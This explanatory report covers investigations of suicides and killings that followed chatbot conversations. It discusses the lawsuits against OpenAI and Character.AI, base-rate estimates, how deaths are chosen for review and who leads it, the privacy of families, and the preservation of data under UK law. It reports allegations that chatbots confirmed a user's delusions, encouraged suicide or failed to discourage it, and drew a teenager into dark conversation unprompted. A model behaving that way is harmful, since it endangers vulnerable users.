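# Investigating Deaths Involving AI Conversations While Protecting Families' Privacy

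## What these deaths are, who investigates them, and whose privacy is at stake

An AI-involved death is one that follows conversations with an AI system that may be relevant to the death. The term covers suicides and killings of others by someone who had been using the system, and it does not imply that the system caused the death. The known cases involve chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer typed messages in fluent prose. Many people use them as confidants. Up to one in eight American adolescents turn to them for help with their mental health, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI.

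The person who dies leaves a conversation log, the stored record of what the user and the system wrote to each other, with times and any attached data. For an investigator, it can be the fullest evidence of someone's last months, because it has both sides of every exchange the user did not delete, while friends remember selectively and diaries have gaps. It may also be the most private thing the person left. People tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, about themselves and everyone around them, and few probably imagined a parent or a coroner reading them. There is no agreed standard procedure yet for reviewing such a death, so each family, police force and court decides for itself how much of the log to read and who else may see it.

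Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (December 2026), his father, Charbel, says the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek philosophers' term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. The family is suing OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot drew Mathias into dark philosophical talk unprompted. OpenAI is contesting the group of suits that includes this one. Anyone with the log can check that count, unlike a relative's memory, but the count does not show how the words affected him. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that, according to the family's complaint, the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book he had read about Marcus Aurelius. The same coverage also reveals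 what he had written on the back of a painting.

### The known cases and the lawsuits

Nobody knows how many such deaths there have been. Tuovinen, in *Death by AI*, searched three public databases of AI incidents and found two cases in which people suspected a chatbot of driving someone to suicide. Chung, Bernier and Hudon, in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched news reports and found 36 separate cases in 71 articles, some of them hospitalisations rather than deaths. The two searches differ too much in method for the higher count to show that cases are increasing, and newspapers tend to report severe cases. The evidence behind the coverage is also thin. Of the 61 articles whose evidence Chung and colleagues categorised, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and one on police or medical documents.

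A handful of cases dominate the discussion. A Belgian man died by suicide in 2023 after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai, and his widow took the exchanges to a newspaper. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in 2024 after long exchanges on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. His mother sued, and a judge rejected the company's free-speech defence in May 2025, according to ABC7 News's *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025). The parties later agreed to settle. Adam Raine died at 16 in the spring of 2025, and his parents brought the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The company denies responsibility. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, had confided in ChatGPT without her family's knowledge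 before her death, and her mother disclosed this in a newspaper essay. In England, a coroner held an inquest into the death of Luca Walker, a teenager who had also used ChatGPT.

Two of the well-known cases involve killing other people. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusions about her for months. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and did not address the merits (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, 2025). In the second case, families of those killed and injured in the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 sued OpenAI. They alleged that it had failed to report the shooter to the authorities although her account had been flagged for gun violence (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI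 disputes later plaintiffs' claims about how it decided not to report her (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

Many of the private suits against OpenAI are now grouped in San Francisco, where one judge handles their common questions. The group began with twelve suits, eight of which the families' lawyers had described in their motion. Five of those eight concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog. The people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of the five were adults, though public argument is mostly about children. By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits. Other suits are proceeding in federal court, including one by Soelberg's own estate. A judge refused to pause that suit in April, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal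 wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

State lawsuits came later, with Kentucky suing Character.AI in January 2026 and Florida suing OpenAI in June. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compare the complaints and find large identical passages, although each state filed in its own courts. The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when the chatbot promoted suicide and violence, assisted with them or failed to discourage them, and gave dangerous medical advice. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that any new policy should apply to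 the whole industry.

Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026) reports that all of the states' allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide. The states reply that the current version is not clearly less dangerous. Two people could type the same words a few months apart and get different answers, so a reviewer of any death needs to know which version of the system the person was using. The conversation log alone may not show this. The version is part of the system record, which is what the company holds beyond the conversation: model version, memory, safety flags, human reviews and account actions.

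### Who looks into such a death, and why

The police usually investigate first, to find out whether anyone committed a crime. If nobody did, they may have little to tell the family. Lebanese security forces examined Mathias Habib's devices, and his relatives say they then received no information for three months. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, states that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. This is a lawyer's summary of a police file, and ruling out those causes does not establish another. Prosecutors have also begun to look at the company that makes the chatbot. In Florida, prosecutors read the ChatGPT logs of the alleged gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and the state's attorney general then opened a criminal inquiry into what part the chatbot had played, the Miami Herald reported.

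A coroner is an official who establishes who died and how, when and where. In England and Wales, the coroner may hold an inquest, a public hearing that finds facts but does not decide liability. If those facts point to a continuing risk to life, the coroner writes a prevention of future deaths report to a body able to act on it. In much of the United States, a medical examiner does similar work, generally without a public hearing. The examiner determines the medical cause and classifies the death under a category such as suicide, homicide or accident, often without needing to examine the dead person's laptop.

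Civil courts decide whether a defendant owes compensation or must change its conduct. In the San Francisco cases, much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families argue that it is a product with a defective design, because the company put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defect without having been careless. The eight states rely instead on consumer protection law, and their cases may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A state could win such a case even if nobody had established why any particular person died.

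The company asks whether its system behaved as intended and what to change. It is the only investigator that starts with the system record, and the one most likely to become a defendant. Saltz and Leibowicz write that AI companies are working out how to handle suicide risk largely in isolation, and that legal sensitivity and competition limit what they share. They list how to report on this work while protecting users' privacy among the questions the industry has not settled.

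Researchers look for patterns across deaths. Their established method is the psychological autopsy, a structured reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind and circumstances from records and interviews with informants (relatives, friends, clinicians and others who knew the person). Journalists ask what happened and whether the public should know, and they are sometimes the first outsiders a family shows the conversation log.

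This work serves three distinct purposes: explaining one death, assigning liability for it, and preventing others. Someone trying to explain a death needs the whole record, including routine conversations such as homework help, and must be free to conclude that the death can't be explained. Lawyers arguing over liability select the evidence that helps their side. The Volokh Conspiracy cautions that the families' motion is necessarily a partisan presentation, and the defence will be selective too. OpenAI is likely to argue that the people harmed were in crisis long before they used ChatGPT. To support that argument, its lawyers would have to search the chat log and medical history for earlier unhappiness. A family that sues may therefore expose more of the dead person's life than one that does not. Prevention requires much less information about any individual. An engineer correcting a dangerous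 pattern of replies needs the replies, what led up to them, and the model version, but usually not the person's name.

### Four privacy interests

The person who died has an interest in post-mortem privacy, which means control over private information after death. The law protects this interest unevenly. The general data protection rules of the European Union and the United Kingdom cover only living people, though some EU countries add provisions for the dead. A friend who appears in a log may therefore have clearer rights over it than the person who wrote it. The person who died may not have wanted secrecy, however. Soelberg posted hours of video of his conversations on YouTube, while Rottenberg told her family nothing about hers.

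Close relatives have an interest in both disclosure and privacy. They want to know what happened, but the log also describes them, often at their worst and always from someone else's point of view, with no chance to reply. A parent who asks for the full record may not realize this until it arrives.

Third parties are people who appear in a log but are neither the user nor the company, such as a friend, a teacher or a former partner. Relatives are third parties too, but they often hold the device and have some say in what happens to it, while a friend may not know that the log exists. A San Francisco case in which nobody died gives some idea of what third parties have to fear. A woman is suing OpenAI anonymously, alleging that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her while it fuelled his delusions about her. A judge ordered the company to keep the man's account suspended,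 as Bloomberg Law reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

After a killing, the victim's family has a strong claim to know what the killer wrote, and Suzanne Adams's estate complains that OpenAI has declined to hand over the full history. The family may also have the most to fear from publication, because a killer's log can be full of accusations that the victim can no longer answer. Newspapers have already published those against Adams.

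Relatives of the same person can want opposite things. One may be ready to go public to warn other parents, while another wants the name kept out of the papers. A relative who sues for damages must accept that opposing lawyers will read everything. The Connecticut deaths left two estates from a single household. They are suing the same defendants through different law firms, one in state court and one in federal court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Both estates blame the chatbot, but one represents Soelberg, who died after using it, and the other represents Suzanne Adams, whom he killed.

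De-identification means removing details or making them less specific so that a record is hard to link to a person. It can protect a teacher or a friend fairly well, but it does little for parents in a town where everybody knows whose child died. It also cannot settle a dispute between two relatives who both know who wrote every line.

### The invented case of M.

M. is an invented person, aged 19, who died by suicide and left five months of chatbot conversations on a laptop. M.'s parents are separated. The mother, who has the laptop, wants the coroner and the chatbot company to read all the conversations, and she thinks other families should be able to learn from them. The father wants nobody outside the family to read any of them. Many are about the separation, and anyone who knows the family would recognise him. M. also wrote about a friend by name, repeating things the friend had said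 in confidence, and nobody has told the friend about this.

In this invented case, M. was an adult who left no will and never said who could see the conversations. M. was not violent toward anyone else, so no victims' family has a claim. The interests of M., the parents and the friend are still hard to reconcile, because the passages most likely to explain M.'s last weeks are about the father and the friend.

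## Choosing which deaths to review and who should lead

The simplest rule would be to review every suicide by someone who used a chatbot, including M.'s. Reviewers could apply it without opening a chat log, since asking a relative one question may be enough. But it would cover so many deaths that it would hardly narrow down which ones to review.

### How many users would die anyway

Take ChatGPT alone. It had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, as CTV News reported, and the world's suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, the expected number is:

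900,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 81,000 deaths a year

That is about 1,560 a week, and it is what one should expect if ChatGPT had no effect on anybody, good or bad.

The rate is up to date, since 2021 is still the latest year on the World Health Organization's *Suicide data* page, with an estimated 727,000 deaths. The age-adjusted rate for that year was 8.9 per 100,000, down from 9.0 in 2019, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). Using 8.9 lowers the result to 80,100. The number of users has changed far more. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, which would mean about 107,000 deaths. That may be too high, because the company's method can count one person several times, for example if they have two accounts, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026).

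The calculation also wrongly assumes that users match the world's population in age and country. UN News (2025) gives regional suicide rates from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa. Applied to all 900 million users, those rates would give 36,000 and 103,500 deaths. The official rates are probably too low, since officials record some suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent. Only 86 of the 183 countries in the WHO estimates have death registration good enough to use directly. The 900 million are also not the same people every week, so the estimate covers only people who used ChatGPT in roughly the week before they died. A rule that counted any use in the past year would include more deaths. Finally, people in despair may turn to a chatbot more than others do, which would raise the number of deaths among users even if the chatbot did them no harm.

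These corrections leave the figure in the tens of thousands, or a little above. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 810 more people would die each year. That would be terrible, but nobody could detect it, or a 1% reduction, in a baseline that shifts by 27,000 depending on which user count is right. So the fact that many users have died is not evidence of harm, and a reviewer who opened logs at random would find distressing ones even if the chatbot had made no difference.

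OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that is 1.35 million people a week, as Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* calculates. With 1.2 billion, it would be 1.8 million. Even if all 1,560 expected deaths were among the 1.35 million, which is surely not so, about one in 870 of them would die that week. (The number of users cancels out, so doubts about it do not affect this ratio.) The 0.15% estimate is more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that it might change materially as its methods improved. Still, clinicians have long known that most people at high risk do not die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide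 prevention centre, who estimated that of a hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

### Why the known cases mislead

Tens of thousands of deaths are expected each year, but the public knows of only a few dozen cases. Those cases are not a random sample, because a case becomes public only if someone finds the conversation log, understands what it is, and takes it to a journalist or lawyer who is interested in it.

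Sophie Rottenberg's therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Months after she died, her best friend visited, asked to see the laptop and found the AI conversations, Michigan Public reports. Without that visit, her suicide would have no known connection to AI. Her parents decided not to sue, so a researcher working from court files would still miss the case. Her mother is a journalist, which probably helps explain why the case is known.

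Lawyers further narrow the sample by looking for the conversations with the worst replies. Lawsuits can therefore show how badly a chatbot may respond, but not how often it does. If the chatbot answered well and the person still died, there is nobody to sue and little for the news to report. Reviews of deaths also miss the cases where a chatbot talked someone out of suicide.

Databases of AI incidents inherit these filters because they draw on the news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that such databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English. They searched one run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers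 removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then estimated totals that the databases cannot show. Between 2024 and 2025, American conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from an estimated 4 million to 12 million. Those in which the system encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to about a third. These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's data to every chatbot, and the researchers' model gives only a 59% weight to the conclusion that use grew while harm per conversation fell. Still, the estimates show how the number of cases can grow even as replies become safer. Reviewers can use the known cases to learn what can go wrong, but not to estimate how often it does.

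### Entry rules compared

If including deaths after any chatbot use is too broad, reviews could be limited to people who used one in, say, the last 30 days of their lives. This requires only the dates of use, not the conversations themselves, so the intrusion is slight. It would miss people who stopped earlier, including those who withdrew from everything in their last weeks. It would also include a student who asked for help with an essay the day before they died.

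A more relevant rule would select deaths by content, admitting those where the log contains talk of self-harm or violence. But a person or program would have to search the whole log, including everything the person who died wrote about friends and family. Rottenberg's log ran to nearly 1,800 pages and included recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. A program could return only a yes or no with dates, so no stranger would have to read the log at this stage. But it would do worse with indirect language. Saltz and Leibowicz give the example of people who write that they are a burden or feel cut off from others, which is harder to detect than an outright statement. Mathias Habib's family alleges that dark philosophical talk caused the harm, which OpenAI contests. A search for words about self-harm could miss a philosophical conversation, such as one about Marcus Aurelius.

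Reviewing deaths only when a family asks would reproduce most of the bias in the known cases. It would miss people without close family, families who never learn that a log exists, and those too ashamed or exhausted to come forward. This approach seems the most respectful because it intrudes only where a relative has invited it, but the log may describe a different relative.

The company's safety flags, which its software puts on worrying conversations, have the advantage of existing before anyone dies, but they can be wrong in both directions. OpenAI explains in a footnote that to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations it has to accept false alarms, much as a good test for a rare disease may pick out more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that the company's classifier, the program that rates content, sometimes underestimates how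 severe the content is. A flag also can't start a review on its own, because the company usually doesn't know which of its users have died. Someone has to give the company the dead person's name, which is also an intrusion, though the company can keep its answer short. OpenAI already runs an optional feature that alerts a contact chosen by the user when self-harm comes up in a worrying way, and the alert gives the general reason without any of the conversation. It could confirm a flag to a coroner in the same way. A more serious problem is that if flags led to reviews, a company would have a reason to flag less.

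The best arrangement is probably to screen every suicide and fully review only some. In each case, the investigator would ask whether the person had used a chatbot in the last month and record yes, no or unknown, which reveals very little about the person. A full review would follow if a relative asked for one, if the company confirmed a flag, or if someone examining the device for other reasons found talk of self-harm or violence. Reviewers would also read a random sample of the other cases where the answer was yes. England and Wales have roughly 6,000 suicides a year. If a third of those people had used a chatbot in their last month (a share invented for this example), reading one log in twenty would mean about 100 a year. Without a random sample, nobody will know what an ordinary log looks like before a suicide, so any log from a lawsuit will look unusually damning.

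The sample is also the hardest part to defend, because reviewers would read the chat logs of people whose families never asked for a review. Relatives should be able to refuse. Refusals will bias the sample somewhat, but reviewers can at least count them, while nobody can count the families who never call a lawyer.

Killings need broader selection criteria. There are hundreds a year in England and Wales, and the police normally seize the suspect's devices anyway, so asking about chatbots in every case is feasible. A full review would usually have to wait until any trial was over.

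### Who could lead

Whoever leads the review decides who reads the conversation log, so the choice of leader matters to the family as much as the rule for selecting which deaths to review. Six kinds of leader are plausible.

| Lead | Independence | Power to compel | Confidentiality | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | None | Has its own records; no power over anyone else | High, on its own terms | Days or weeks |
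| Civil court | High | Strong, including sworn testimony | Low at trial; settlements are often secret | Years |
| Coroner (England and Wales) | High | Strong at home, weak abroad | Low, because the inquest is public | Months, sometimes years |
| Child death or suicide review panel | Fairly high | Usually weak over companies | High | Months |
| Confidential national inquiry | High | Weak; depends on cooperation | Very high | Years, for patterns |
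| Safety investigator | High | Strong within its own industry | High for testimony; the report is public | Weeks for first facts, a year or more for the rest |

The company should run its own review, which it can do quickly because it already has the system record. But it cannot be the only reviewer, because it has a conflict of interest and may not survive long enough to finish. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). It is still operating, but a new owner might have little interest in finishing an inquiry into old deaths.

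Civil courts have the strongest investigative tools, but a settlement can end a case before the court has established anything. In October 2024, for example, Sewell Setzer's mother sued over his death. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed to discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings included neither the terms nor any admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit.

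It took longer than that. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court dockets published by an app maker, records that the plaintiffs permanently gave up their claims on 15 October 2026, three days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. The settlement was part of a wider one with numerous claimants. After almost two years, the court had made no findings about how Setzer died, and no court will now use the evidence in his case to decide whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. By Moen's count, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of 25 October 2026. This is not a criticism of the families, since a settlement can spare a mother from hearing her son's messages read out in court, and she owes the public nothing. But because lawsuits can settle before a court finds any facts, a society that relies on them to investigate deaths will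 often not learn what happened.

In England and Wales a coroner must investigate every suspected suicide, whether or not anyone sues, and no private agreement can stop an inquest. The coroner can order people to produce documents, but such an order is hard to enforce against a company in California. The coroner is a strong choice to lead a review meant to establish facts, but the hearing is public, so those facts are hard to keep private.

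Review panels are gentler. In England, the law requires a panel of local professionals to review the death of every child under 18, and American states have similar teams. Some American states and counties also review adult suicides, with a medical examiner, clinicians, police officers and others privately sharing what they know. These panels are good at noticing when a school and a hospital each knew only part of what happened. But a county panel is in no position to make OpenAI disclose which model version a person used.

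The UK also has the National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health (NCISH), based at the University of Manchester. It identifies people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, sends a questionnaire to the clinicians who treated them, and publishes patterns without names. This is the best model available for measuring how common chatbot use is before suicide. However, only about a quarter of people who die by suicide in the UK have had that recent contact, and the questionnaire goes to the clinician, who in a case like Rottenberg's would have had nothing to report. A similar inquiry into chatbot use would also need to ask families.

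### Review without blame

Safety investigators protect testimony because they expect people to speak more freely when their words cannot be used against them. Under the international rules for air accident investigation, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. England applied this approach to health care with the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which began work in October 2023. HSSIB can require people to answer questions and hand over documents, and it must generally keep what witnesses tell it confidential unless the High Court orders otherwise.

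It suits chatbot companies because their employees know important things that chat logs don't record. A log shows what the chatbot wrote, but not whether an engineer had warned about that kind of reply or why a team set a threshold where it did. If a company faces 33 lawsuits, its lawyers will tell that engineer it is best to say nothing. Air accident investigators also work with a record much like a chat log, the cockpit voice recording, which captures people's last words. American law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, to release the recording, but the board publishes a transcript of the relevant parts.

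A serious objection is that the arrangement shields companies. Unlike a frightened pilot who admits a mistake, a chatbot maker is a rich corporation that holds nearly all the evidence. It could disclose its most damaging facts in a protected process, where families cannot use them, and then advertise its cooperation. "No blame" may also sound insulting to a parent who thinks somebody is to blame.

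The usual reply is that the law can protect what people tell investigators without protecting the facts. Courts could still order any logs, system records and internal emails that they could have ordered before, and the lawsuits would continue alongside the review. American air crash investigations work roughly this way. The safety board's conclusions about the cause of a crash are not admissible in a damages suit, but lawyers can use the factual evidence its investigators gather. Manufacturers' engineers take part in the investigation, but lawyers for the claimants and the insurers do not.

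This answers most of the objection, but only if the investigator can demand the system record. If cooperation is voluntary, the company gets the protection while choosing what to show. Even if the investigator can demand the record, an engineer might admit only in a protected interview that the company knew of the danger, and the family would have to prove it by other means. But families in the Character.AI cases gave up their chance of a public finding in exchange for a settlement. Compared with what lawsuits have delivered, protected testimony takes less away from families than it first appears to.

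No such investigator exists for chatbots. HSSIB deals with health care in England, and the American board deals with transport. Until a government creates one, the most workable arrangement in a country with coroners is for the coroner to lead the investigation of each death, a confidential inquiry to collect the answers about chatbot use across all the deaths, and the company to supply evidence without directing the review.

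### Applying the choice to M.

Suppose M.'s invented death happened in England. At 19, M. was too old for a child death panel, and NCISH would send a questionnaire only if M. had recently been in contact with mental health services. The coroner would have to investigate regardless, whether or not M.'s parents asked for an investigation or objected to one.

Investigators can easily answer the question about recent use from the dates on the laptop, without reading the conversations. M.'s mother has asked for a full review, and under the sequence proposed here one relative's request is enough. The father should not be able to veto the review, because then anyone who appeared badly in a log could prevent others from reading it, and he appears in this one often. His objection should limit how many people read the log. The coroner could appoint a single reader from outside the family, who would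 pass on only what is relevant to the death.

He wanted nobody outside the family to have the conversations, but the company probably already has its own copy. To find the system record, the company needs to know which account was M.'s, and the mother can tell it that without sending the log.

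## Preserving the conversation records

The company's copy of M.'s conversations may not last. Some chatbot records are deleted on a schedule that starts before the person dies, and a relative who closes the account can erase the rest in a few minutes. Somebody has to ask the company within days to keep the records, long before a coroner can know whether they matter.

### What can vanish, and when

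ChatGPT keeps saved conversations until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A deleted conversation disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Its support staff cannot restore the conversation. The exceptions to deletion are conversations OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account, and those it must keep longer for security or legal reasons. Temporary chats do not appear in the user's history unless the user saves them, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

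Conversations that the person deleted or chose not to save in their last weeks disappear first. These may explain the most about the death, and they are also the ones the person most clearly wanted gone. If someone deleted a conversation three weeks before dying, a reviewer has about nine days after the death to save it. Files that the user saved separately can remain after the chat is deleted. Someone who used ChatGPT without logging in leaves no saved history.

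Relatives who delete an account can destroy more of the conversation records than scheduled deletion would. Deletion is permanent, and OpenAI then erases nearly all the account's data within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *How to delete your account*. Anyone who can verify the account's email address or linked phone number can delete it online. A parent closing a dead child's accounts could therefore destroy the conversation log without knowing it existed. Someone who only wants to stop the payments can cancel the subscription and keep the account.

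Some platforms also automatically delete the data of users who have been inactive for a certain period, as Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, warns in *Preserving information about a child's online activity following a coroner's request* (2025). OpenAI lists no such rule for saved ChatGPT conversations, but other companies may have one.

Families can lose access to conversations even if they have the device. A laptop may show months of conversations only because its browser is still logged in to the company's computers, and if someone logs out without knowing the password, the family can no longer see them. Some locked phones erase their data after too many wrong passcodes. It is safest to keep the device charged, stay logged in and avoid guessing passwords.

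Relatives cannot save the system record because only the company has it. OpenAI's retention page states how long the company keeps chats and files, but not how long it keeps safety flags, human reviews or the model version behind a reply. A reviewer should assume that the company could delete these records early.

### What a preservation request should name

Coroners in England and Wales have a template letter for children's deaths. It gives the child's name, date of birth, email addresses and mobile number, then lists the online services concerned and any usernames. A chatbot company needs those details to find the account, but a useful request would go further and name:

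- the date of death, and any other accounts under the same email addresses or phone numbers;
- the period to cover, starting well before the last conversations;
- all conversations with their times, including archived ones and any deleted or temporary ones that still exist;
- uploaded and generated files, projects, and anything the system had stored as a memory about the user;
- the model version behind each reply, safety flags, human reviews, alerts and account actions;
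- a written reply stating what the company found, what it had already deleted and when it will stop keeping the rest.

Without that reply, a family may believe for months that a company has saved something it never found.

Preserving a record intrudes much less than reading it, because the company already has the data and preserving it reveals nothing to anyone else. Nobody can reverse a deletion, but a coroner who later decides the preserved conversations are irrelevant can let the company delete them.

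A 2025 dispute showed how such a hold can work and why people object to one. In a lawsuit brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to keep consumers' ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the company stored this material separately, let only a small, audited legal and security team access it, and used it only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI still fought the order, arguing that it broke the company's privacy commitments to users. That objection is fair for an order covering a vast number of living people who did nothing to prompt it, but much weaker for a hold on one dead person's account, though even that account contains other people's private information.

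The order's main obligations ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI said it would keep some data from April to September, so deleted conversations of Americans who died that summer may still exist because of a newspaper's lawsuit.

### The Roome case

Julian Sweeney, known as Jools, died in Gloucestershire in April 2022, aged 14. His case concerns social media, and there is no suggestion that he had been using a chatbot, but it involved the same kinds of record. *R (Roome) v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire* (Warby and Williams, 2026) describes how a police officer with no training in digital forensics looked through Julian's phone by hand. She could not review anything on Snapchat because it was logged out. She knew of one TikTok account, and his mother, Ellen Roome, later identified two more.

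The officer also asked TikTok for his data, but TikTok declined to provide it without a court order. She could not get one because she was not investigating an indictable offence (a crime serious enough for a jury trial). The inquest that September lasted less than 30 minutes, and no witness gave evidence in person.

The coroner had not contacted TikTok. A lawyer for the company later told the High Court that it had deleted some data on Julian's use of the app under its ordinary retention policy before it learned of his death. It still had records of his logins and lists of videos he had liked. Warby and Williams do not record whether the police request mentioned his death, or whether anyone asked TikTok to keep the data while the police looked for a legal way to obtain it. TikTok might have agreed to that, since keeping the data would not have disclosed anything.

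Roome sold her business and investigated the death herself. The limited data she obtained from TikTok showed about 30 logins a day. Investigators she hired found a message suggesting that a stranger may have tricked Julian out of his Instagram account a week before he died. She is suing TikTok companies in Delaware, alleging that the app's design played a part in his death. The companies have asked the court to dismiss the claim.

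On 16 July 2026 the High Court quashed the first inquest and ordered a new one. The judges' eight reasons included the limited examination of Julian's devices and the lack of any data from social media companies. They did not predict that the new inquest would reach a different conclusion. They also stressed that only some of the new lines of inquiry involved TikTok, which had not opposed the application.

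Doughty Street Chambers (2026), a group of barristers, cautions against generalising from the case. Two of the court's reasons, the witnesses police had not properly questioned and the mother's own evidence, apparently had nothing to do with social media and might have justified a new inquest by themselves. So the case does not establish that an inquest is inadequate whenever nobody has obtained the social media data. But a new inquest may come too late for some of the evidence, because the new coroner can demand the data TikTok still has but not the data it deleted.

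### Data preservation notices

The law changed while Roome was campaigning. Section 101 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom obtain information from online services for a coroner investigating a child's death. Parliament amended the section in 2025, and since 30 September of that year a coroner has also been able to have Ofcom issue a data preservation notice, which requires an online service to keep a dead child's data. Seeing the data requires a separate request.

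The Chief Coroner's guidance, *Obtaining information regarding the use of online services* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), sets out how a coroner can have a child's data preserved. The coroner writes to Ofcom with the child's name, date of birth and any known email addresses, and names the services that may be relevant. Each service that receives a notice must keep whatever it holds about the child and act without delay to prevent deletion. If it finds nothing, it must tell Ofcom. The notice lasts a year, and the service may delete the data when it expires unless the coroner extends it. The coroner can do this as often as necessary, by up to six months at a time.

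Under the guidance, coroners should ask the family about the child's accounts whenever they cannot rule out that online activity is relevant. The family need not be certain of the answers. Even so, this is a lot to ask of people in the first days after a child's death, and Ofcom has acknowledged the strain of searching a child's device for usernames.

Coroners made 119 preservation requests between 30 September 2025 and 29 May 2026, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). The services complied with all of them, though a service can presumably comply by replying that it found no account. Over the same period, coroners made only seven requests through Ofcom to see data. Coroners may have made other requests directly to the companies, and they will make more as inquests proceed, but it seems that often nobody reads a child's data after it is preserved.

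The requests were also spread very unevenly across areas and months. Of the more than 70 coroner areas in England and Wales, 18 made any requests, and Hertfordshire made 17 of them. Coroners made 44 requests in March and none in April or May. Chance could explain some of this, but whether a child's records survived probably depended partly on which coroner had the case.

### Jools' Law and its exceptions

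Section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, known as Jools' Law, is meant to make preservation routine. A senior coroner in England or Wales who learns that the body of a child aged 5 to 17 is in their area must notify Ofcom within five working days, which triggers the preservation process. The coroner does not have to notify Ofcom if they decide that the law does not require an investigation, or are satisfied that a notice would serve no purpose because the child's internet use is irrelevant to the death. Services would keep the data for an initial six months instead of a year.

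Most of this was not yet in force in July 2026. Ministers had commenced only one small provision, on 29 June. It allows the regulations that will specify which kinds of service receive a notice automatically to refer to outside documents that change over time, such as research on which services are popular with children. Until the main duty starts, coroners still decide whether to make a request and must name the services themselves. Anyone handling a new case should check whether ministers have since commenced the rest.

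With weekends and bank holidays, five working days can end after a chat has been deleted. A coroner who learned of a death on 23 December 2026 would have until 4 January, but OpenAI's copy of a temporary chat from 4 December could be gone by 3 January.

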